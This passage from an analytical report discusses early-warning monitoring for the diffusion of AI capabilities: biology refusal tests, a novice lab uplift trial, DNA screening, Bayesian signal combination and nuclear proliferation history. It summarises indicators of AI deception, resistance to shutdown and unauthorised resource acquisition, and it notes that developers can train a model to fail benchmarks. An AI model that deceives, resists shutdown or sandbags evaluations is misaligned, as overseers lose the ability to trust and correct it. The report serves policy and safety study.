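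The scores depend on expert judgement, so a Red rating is a reason to test a tool, not proof that it works as feared. Zakaria recommends urgent hands-on testing of the priority tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the Index doesn't disclose which 57 tools it assessed, so outsiders can't easily check the ratings. The secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of the most worrying free tools would help people who want to misuse them.

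RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive" and is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory. It is meant to search the web for new tools in near real time, use a language model to sort their descriptions, and send the most important ones to experts. It would publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. The Observatory should find new tools faster, though expert review could still be a bottleneck.

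NTI's scan is already more frequent, with editions in March and May 2026. NTI says the scan covers capabilities expected in the next 6 to 18 months. The May edition found steady, incremental progress in biological tools. It is too early to judge the March edition's forecasts because most of the period they cover is still to come.

### Refusals and the open-weight lag

Much of the recent evidence on open-weight chatbots is about whether they refuse to answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models it tested, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. The test measured whether the model answered and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct.

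The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology tasks, all of which had both legitimate and harmful uses. That result looks worse than CAISI's, probably because the two groups asked the model different things. CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

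Refusals can also change while a model's ability stays the same. The American nonprofit SecureBio regularly gives models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of benign prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A monitor who mistook refusals for lack of knowledge would have wrongly concluded that the model had become much more capable.

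The lag in biology is harder to estimate than the lag in hacking. SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported that gpt-oss scored below o3 on biological risk tests, even in a version meant to show the worst case. By then o3 had been out for 111 days, so gpt-oss was more than 111 days behind.

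Open-weight models scored higher than Claude Opus 5 in one small comparison. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded reports on a laboratory method and gave Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 85%, against 75% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 refused the question. But the comparison used only one question and one grader, and K3 fell to 75% at a lower effort setting. None of these results supports an estimate as specific as AISI's 4 to 7 months for hacking.

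The best closed models may also be improving slowly in biology. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. Such a plateau makes any measured lag less reliable, as with Llama 3.1.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

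In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A model that good might be able to coach a beginner. The nonprofit Active Site tested this in a trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists use this type of virus to carry genes into cells. The staff who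 judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6.

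The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI looks much more helpful in studies done entirely on a computer. CSIS cites one in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. If one in ten could do this with the internet alone, about one in three could with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found that AI helped novices substantially, though only ten people did its written and multiple-choice tasks.

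The laboratory result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them, including 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
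| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, although they knew the most about the work. There were only 17 of them, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is still a reason for caution about any tracker that relies on specialists' judgement, including the Global Risk Index.

### Bad advice and missing skill

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It found that only 29 people in the AI group had used a workable plan for the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA. The trial's researchers had recorded 56 people as choosing the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. That success rate of about 21% seemed to show that beginners lacked hands-on skill. Among people with a workable plan, the rate was up to 41%.

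Wrong advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab.

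Newer models still make many other mistakes. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of complete plans for this kind of work, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote an acceptable protocol in 27% of attempts. Given ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, it solved 36 at least once. If its errors were spread randomly across tasks, it would have solved about 48, so some tasks seem to be beyond it. A novice would also have to recognise which of the ten protocols were acceptable.

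Some researchers think test scores are already enough of a warning. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models have raised the risk. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating inexperience as a safeguard. They say a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and that the simplest route to harm needs only basic skills. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, but they think an attacker may not need that skill.

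The trial supports part of this. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture within eight weeks, although experts had expected it to be hard to learn without a mentor. But 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in that time, which is evidence against the idea that people learn basic skills quickly.

CSIS puts more weight on materials and laboratories, which a chatbot can't supply. The bacteriophage project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and a lot of laboratory testing. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) also examines the gap between biosecurity tests and an estimate of real-world risk. The Active Site trial didn't test whether participants could get materials, because the researchers provided them. A novice working alone would have had more trouble getting them. But an actual attacker could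 use newer models and practise for longer than eight weeks.

Much of the disagreement is about which barrier matters most, and AI is lowering the barriers at different speeds. Each generation of models gives better advice, and automation may eventually replace some of the hands-on practice. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built it, stocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns, and it handled only DNA and related molecules. AI has changed the materials barrier least. A model's high test score is therefore a good reason to start building defences, even though it is a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

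### Laboratory trials and DNA orders

Repeating the laboratory trial would give a better indicator than more test scores. METR proposes running one about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range that developers of biology benchmarks have spent, but it took four people more than a year.

The first trial's results came too late to warn about open-weight models. Hong and colleagues published them on 18 February 2026, about six months after the work ended. By then the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had been ahead of o3, one of the models in the trial, on the general ECI for about three weeks. If biological ability roughly follows general ability, the public could download a model as helpful as o3 before anyone outside the project knew how helpful o3 was. Enrolling participants continuously, which METR suggests as an option, would help, and so would releasing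 a short result before the full paper.

METR's proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial goes badly. Nobody can do that once the weights are published, so an open-weight developer would have to wait for the trial before releasing the model, or rely on a trial of a closed model with similar abilities.

Governments and developers could also agree in advance on what result would trigger action. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* describes a workshop where experts recommended "if–then" thresholds based on measurable risks. The forecasters' answers suggest a possible threshold of 25% success in the AI group, against 5% with the internet alone. They expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. A 25% result would raise their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused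 outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. A trial of the same size would very probably detect a difference between 5% and 25%, though it could easily miss a doubling of the success rate.

DNA orders are closer to actual harm than tests or trials are. Many biological projects depend on companies that make DNA to order, and these companies can check both the sequence and the customer. A rise in suspicious orders from people with no connection to a laboratory would suggest that someone was trying to turn a design into a physical product, which tests and trials cannot show. It would give little evidence of whether an AI model had helped, or which one.

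However, screening has gaps. Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated sequences could get past screening tools, which prompted work on better detection, according to Zakaria. CSIS reports that an update to the American government's screening framework, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later. By May 2026, NTI had identified the first serious bipartisan bill to make screening mandatory. Such a law could stop individual orders, but it would provide early warning only if companies also had to report suspicious orders to someone who could compare them.

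## Combining signals: false alarms, misses and deception

An office that collected reports of suspicious DNA orders, chip sales and model tests would still have to decide when they together justified a warning. Military intelligence agencies have had a method for this, called indications and warning, since the early Cold War, when American analysts used it to watch for missile launches, troop deployments and arms build-ups.

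### Working backwards from the event

Analysts start from the event they fear and list the steps an actor would have to take to bring it about. *Combating Surprise*, an article in the CIA's journal, calls this developing a "pathway of antecedent steps". For each step, the analysts write down what an outsider could observe, how much of it should count as an alarm, and who will respond and how. They decide this beforehand because a single sign is easy to explain away when it appears.

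In the indications and warning method, an indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it has happened. A large chip order is an indicator of diffusion, and the April 2023 press reports that Musk had bought 10,000 graphics chips were an indication. *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* (Lilly, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the method against hacking because NATO members were unhappy that they mostly responded to attacks after they happened.

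*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, lists seven indicators that operators may no longer be able to prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. They include deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The report also sets out a scale of warning levels, starting at Level 0, where nobody has seen any sign. At Level 1, signs appear only in research. Isolated incidents in real use bring the risk to Level 2, and two or more indicators in the same system can bring it to Level 3. At Level 5, control measures have failed and harm is widespread.

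*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), rated several recent incidents at Level 2. It also found three different indicators in one of them, which could have justified Level 3 or even Level 4 under the written criteria. IST may have given more weight to how rare the incidents were. But the criteria don't specify which consideration takes priority, so two analysts could assign different levels to the same evidence. The scale also doesn't name who must act at each level, and IST left countermeasures to later publications.

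Diffusion needs a different scale from IST's loss-of-control scale, whose levels rise as incidents become more common and more harmful. IST's approach suits a danger that may build up gradually, but nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer publishes them, so a diffusion scale has to reach its highest level before then. Analysts worried about diffusion also need different evidence, and watch companies, governments and criminals, while those worried about loss of control watch what AI systems do. Diffusion warnings are easier to check because capabilities spread every few months, while the kind of loss of control that IST fears most is still hypothetical.

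A plan for one capability, solving AISI's Zero Energy network, might look like this. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Step | Observable sign | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model gains the ability | AISI's tests | 5 of 10 runs | Software vendors and power companies start preparing |
| An open-weight developer gathers chips | Purchases, rentals, power supply | About 24,000 H100s, or the equivalent | Government testers put the developer on a watch list |
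| It opens access to a strong general model | The developer's website | General score equal to the closed model's | Government testers run hacking tests within a week |
| The hosted model shows the ability | The testers' report | 1 of 10 runs | Operators install pending fixes and limit remote access |
| The developer publishes the weights | Download page | Any publication | Security teams look for attacks around the clock |

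A thief who copies the closed model's weights can skip everything after the top row, so defenders shouldn't wait for the later signs before they begin work that takes a long time.

### What two signals are worth

Suppose analysts want to know whether a certain company will release a near-frontier model within a year. Before they see any signal, they put the probability at 5%. This starting estimate is the prior. They believe that 80% of companies that succeed place a large chip order beforehand, and that 10% of the others do too. (All these rates are invented.)

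Out of 1,000 such companies, 50 will succeed and 950 will fail. Chip orders come from 40 of the successes and 95 of the failures, so a company that orders chips has a 40 in 135 chance of success, or about 30%. That is about six times the 5% chance for the whole group, but a chip order is still more likely than not to be a false alarm.

Now suppose the company also publishes a paper with a new training method, which 60% of successes and 20% of failures do. If papers and chip orders are independent within each group, 24 successes and 19 failures show both signals. The probability rises to 24 in 43, or about 56%. The same calculation is quicker with odds:

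new odds = old odds × (hit rate / false-alarm rate).

The prior odds are 1 to 19. The chip order multiplies them by 8 and the paper by 3, which gives 24 to 19.

Analysts could raise an alarm for the chip order alone, for either signal, or only for both.

| Rule | Successes caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal | 46 | 266 | 15% |
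| Chip order | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both signals | 24 | 19 | 56% |

Waiting for both signals removes four fifths of the false alarms that the chip order alone would cause, but misses more than half of the successes. The best rule depends on the cost of the response. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of B, it is worth taking when the probability is above C/B. A precaution that costs $100,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million is worth taking above 10%, so the chip order is enough. One that costs $500,000 needs more than 50%, so the defender should wait for the paper as well.

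Signals with a common cause add less information than independent ones. A company that has just raised a billion dollars, for example, tends to buy chips and hire researchers whether or not it will succeed. Suppose the second signal is a hiring spree instead of the paper, with the same overall rates of 60% among successes and 20% among failures, but that among companies with a chip order, 70% of the successes and 50% of the failures also go on a hiring spree. The probability of success given both signals is then 28 in 75.5, or 37%. An analyst who treated the signals as independent would report 56% and wrongly recommend the $500,000 precaution.

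The error from treating repeated reports as independent evidence grows quickly with the number of reports. If five newspapers repeat one leak and an analyst multiplies the odds by 3 for each, a 5% prior becomes 93%. Counting the leak once gives 14%.

There are too few past cases to estimate real rates reliably. If a signal had preceded four of five known diffusion events and appeared in one of ten cases where nothing followed, its rates would match the 80% and 10% above, but the 95% confidence intervals would run from 28% to 99% for the hit rate and from 0.3% to 45% for the false-alarm rate. Depending on where the true rates fell within those intervals, the signal could move a 5% prior to anywhere between 3% and 95%. Both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, but 15 cases still establish little. Measuring a 10% false-alarm rate to within five percentage points would take about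 140 cases where nothing happened. Researchers seldom collect those because they mostly study the companies that succeeded.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

Nuclear weapons provide a longer record of attempts to foresee a dangerous capability. Some of the earliest clues were scientific papers. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) cited recent research, mostly published abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction in uranium was possible.

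A year later, the clue was the absence of such papers. Georgy Flyorov, a physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving as a lieutenant when he came across some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. His warning came 39 months before the United States tested its first bomb, in July 1945.

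The silence was informative because physicists had published a lot about fission until 1940. The war had moved many of them to radar and other military work, which could have explained the silence, but that would have reduced publishing on other subjects too. The Soviet government also had evidence besides Flyorov's letter. Its spies had confirmed the Western project before it recalled him from the front in 1943.

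People remember Flyorov because he was right. Nobody has counted the readers who noticed a gap in a journal and drew the wrong conclusion, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from his story. His method could still work for AI if monitors applied it narrowly. They can now learn little from a leading developer's general silence, but they would learn more if a team that had published on one subject every few months suddenly stopped while its members stayed in their jobs.

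### American estimates of foreign bombs

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were poor. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most probable date, while Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted 20 years and President Truman thought "never". The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson summarises the historian Vince Houghton's argument that the failure was due to how intelligence was organised. Groves had run all nuclear intelligence on Germany, with good results, but nobody had the same control over the effort against the Soviet Union, and analysts can't combine signals that are held in different offices.

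In a 2014 study, the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount looked for a pattern in American estimates of many countries' nuclear capabilities. Koch writes in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery examined American analyses of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found overestimates in nine cases. *Misunderestimation* (2006), apparently an early version of the study, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It reports that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysts' conclusions, although culture, organisations and institutions also contributed.

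Montgomery's main example was North Korea. He argued in 2010 that American warnings about its uranium enrichment had become more ominous as relations worsened, and he doubted that the programme was well developed. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. An estimate can therefore look exaggerated for years and then prove at least partly right, so any count of overestimates is provisional.

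Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, reached almost the opposite conclusion. He compared American, British and German intelligence during the Cold War and calculated that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time. He also found that since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct, and accuracy improved greatly after the early failures. But Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* finds that most forecasts were too pessimistic, especially those by experts outside government.

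Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Montgomery and Mount chose countries suspected of seeking a bomb, while a count of individual estimates may include many easy ones. If only 5% of countries have a weapons programme, an analyst who always answers "no" is right 95% of the time and never warns anyone. The nine overestimates also come from only 16 cases, so the 95% interval for the overestimation rate runs from 30% to 80%. AI monitors can't learn from this record whether to correct for alarmism or complacency.

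Bollfrass found that estimates tended to be better where international inspections were stricter, even when inspectors visited only declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder to conceal. Programmes that imported a lot were harder to judge, though one might expect trade to leave a trail. British and American intelligence agencies were watching A. Q. Khan's purchases for Pakistan and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. This is a reason not to expect too much from chip export data.

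### How AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear weapons spread to few countries, and more slowly than most experts predicted, whereas AI capabilities have usually spread within a year or two. A 5% prior may be reasonable for a particular company matching today's best model in a given year. But the chance that somebody will match it within a few years is close to 100%, so signals about that help mainly to estimate when it will happen.

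A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. AI models can be downloaded, and most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. But anyone with the hardware can test an open-weight model within days of its release, so monitors can confirm open diffusion much faster than nuclear proliferation, which a government can keep secret for years by not testing its bomb. Monitors may never learn of a stolen model, however, and they have less time to correct mistakes than they would with nuclear weapons. If open-weight models catch up in seven months, an annual intelligence estimate may arrive after they have already done so.

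Warnings can change what they predict. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* notes that American assessments of Soviet forces influenced American policy, and through it the Soviet threat itself. Similarly, if officials warn that a Chinese developer is close to a dangerous capability, Washington may tighten chip controls, which could delay the model and make a good warning look like a false alarm. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting warnings simply into successes and failures, and this example shows why. Anyone scoring warnings should also record what people did in response.

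### Inflating, hiding and decoying

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, a principle now called Goodhart's law. Chip counts, for example, track capability partly because developers have bought chips to train models, without regulators in mind. If a government starts to restrict anyone with more than 20,000 chips in one place, some developers will spread their chips over several sites, which will lower the count at each site without changing their capability.

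Developers can inflate a capability, making it look greater than it is, by announcing sites they may never build or by letting benchmark questions get into their training data. Suppose so many weak companies announce large chip orders for publicity that the false-alarm rate in the earlier example rises from 10% to 30%. An order then raises the probability from the 5% prior to only 12%.

Hiding does more to weaken the reassurance from seeing no signal. With the original rates, seeing no chip order lowers the probability from 5% to about 1%. If shell companies and rented chips cut the hit rate from 80% to 40%, the probability falls only to a little over 3%. Even that estimate may be too optimistic for the most worrying actors, because they have the most reason to hide.

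Decoying draws attention to the wrong place. A developer could publicise a modest cluster while it trained its main model on rented chips, or release a weak model to suggest that it had fallen behind. The cases from 2020 to 2026 include plenty of inflating and hiding but no proven decoy. Decoys may be rare, or successful ones may have gone undetected.

A score that changes because the model's capability changed has not been gamed. If Moonshot's removal of hacking data made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, a lower score is correct.

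Faking an ability is hard for a developer, and hiding one is easier. The table gives rough judgements of what each would take.

| Signal | To show more than one has | To show less than one has |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of a chip order | Cheap | Free: say nothing |
| Turbines, substations and cooling | Expensive: buy real equipment | Moderate: rent chips or use several sites |
| Detailed technical paper | Fairly hard: other researchers will try the method | Free: don't publish |
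| Public benchmark score | Cheap: train on similar questions | Cheap: train the model to fail |
| Unpublished test of downloadable weights | Very hard | Moderate: testers may recover the ability with extra training |

The best pairs of signals are those that an actor would have to fake in different ways. In Memphis, the utility supplied part of the evidence for xAI's computing power and environmental lawyers supplied the rest, and xAI would have had trouble falsifying both. Chip location checks could add another signal that is hard to fake.

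### Whether to publish an indicator

Publishing an indicator can make it useless. Chinese supercomputer owners, for example, had reason to disclose less after American sanctions followed earlier announcements. The damage depends on how easily the watched party can change its behaviour. A developer can delete a web page in a minute, but it still needs electricity even if it knows that analysts study substations.

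Secrecy has drawbacks too. Sokolski reports in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* that American agencies' efforts to protect their sources on Khan complicated early public discussion of Pakistan's programme. Outsiders also can't check whether a government kept to a threshold it never published.

Monitors could announce what they measure and what result will trigger action, while keeping the test questions and search methods private and changing them regularly. They could also publish only a forecast's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from its text. When they later release the forecast, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the wording.

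### Reporting duties

Developers already have some of the missing information, and a law could require them to share it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list California's SB 53, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and a US Senate bill as measures that address loss of control and include duties for developers. These measures can help with diffusion only where those duties happen to also apply to it.

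SB 53 shows how little the incidents that developers must report can overlap with those that matter for early warning. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The theft itself spreads the capability to a new actor, so a report made after someone is hurt comes too late for early warning. The law also covers developers at the frontier, but how soon capabilities spread depends on the developers catching up, many of them in China.

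A reporting duty designed to track diffusion would cover different facts. Frontier developers would report when a dangerous capability first appeared in internal tests, so that defenders could start preparing before the release. They would also report any theft of weights within days. Cloud companies would report customers who rent enough chips for a large training run, and the agency receiving these reports could add up one customer's rentals from several providers. IST noticed that companies and institutes disclosed recent incidents in very different levels of detail, and it asks what a standard form should look like. A standard form would also let analysts count cases and estimate the rates they now have to guess.

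Reporting duties can make an absence of reports more informative. If a law raised a signal's hit rate from 40% to 90%, an absence of reports would lower a 5% prior to 0.6% instead of 3.4%. This works only if companies expect to be caught when they fail to report, and only for actors the law can reach.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasts can fill some of the gaps that reporting leaves. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

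A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, uses the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual solution is to score many judgements together. It takes roughly 40 forecasts made at 70% confidence to distinguish someone who is right 70% of the time from someone who is right only half the time.

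Intelligence agencies have rarely kept such scores. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (2014) quotes a scholar as saying that "no one knows" how bad their record is. It argues that regular scoring would help analysts improve and reward them for being accurate. American nuclear assessments improved during the 1960s, which suggests that feedback can work.

AI is a good subject for forecasting tournaments because questions can resolve within months. Organisers could ask each quarter whether an open-weight model will solve Zero Energy by a given date. They would need questions about several developers and skills, because one surprising release could settle ten similar questions at once, and those ten results would provide little more evidence than one. Tournaments can't reveal a theft that nobody discovers. Averaging forecasts also may not correct an error that forecasters share, as when experts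 overestimated novices' success in the laboratory.

### Trigger points

More data won't help if officials ignore it. Sokolski draws on histories of six nuclear programmes, in India, Pakistan, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea and Libya, and two rocket programmes, in Argentina and South Africa. When the United States failed to act, a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason. Officials knew a lot about Pakistan's and Israel's progress but had other priorities or concluded that they had no good options left.

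By contrast, when evidence of a South Korean weapons effort emerged in the late 1970s, the White House almost immediately pressed the country to stop, because it didn't want to be caught out again as it had been with India. India had used American heavy water to make the bomb it tested in 1974, the State Department had denied this, and Congress had responded with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978. The law is probably not the whole explanation, since South Korea also depended on American protection.

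Legal triggers can fail when the official who must act on them does not want to. From 1985, the Pressler Amendment allowed most American aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so until 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and the United States needed Pakistan less.

An AI trigger would be harder to evade if an independent institute decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, and if the response began automatically unless a named official cancelled it in public. Automatic responses are best suited to cheap, reversible steps, such as booking time for tests or warning power companies. Sokolski also recommends modest action on early, ambiguous evidence, before only drastic options remain. Expensive steps should wait for stronger evidence. Any trigger with a threshold measured in chips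 or FLOP also needs an expiry date.

The most useful trigger for open-weight models would fall between the developer hosting a model and publishing its weights. For Kimi K3, the 11 days between the two were enough for a preliminary government test. Developers could agree to wait 30 days, and longer if a model passed a set level in hacking or biology. No American or British agency can force a Chinese company to accept this. But Bollfrass found that analysts learned a lot from the restrictions governments refused to sign, because a refusal showed which options a government wanted to keep. A developer's refusal to wait would be weaker evidence, since the developer might only be worried about losing customers to a faster rival.
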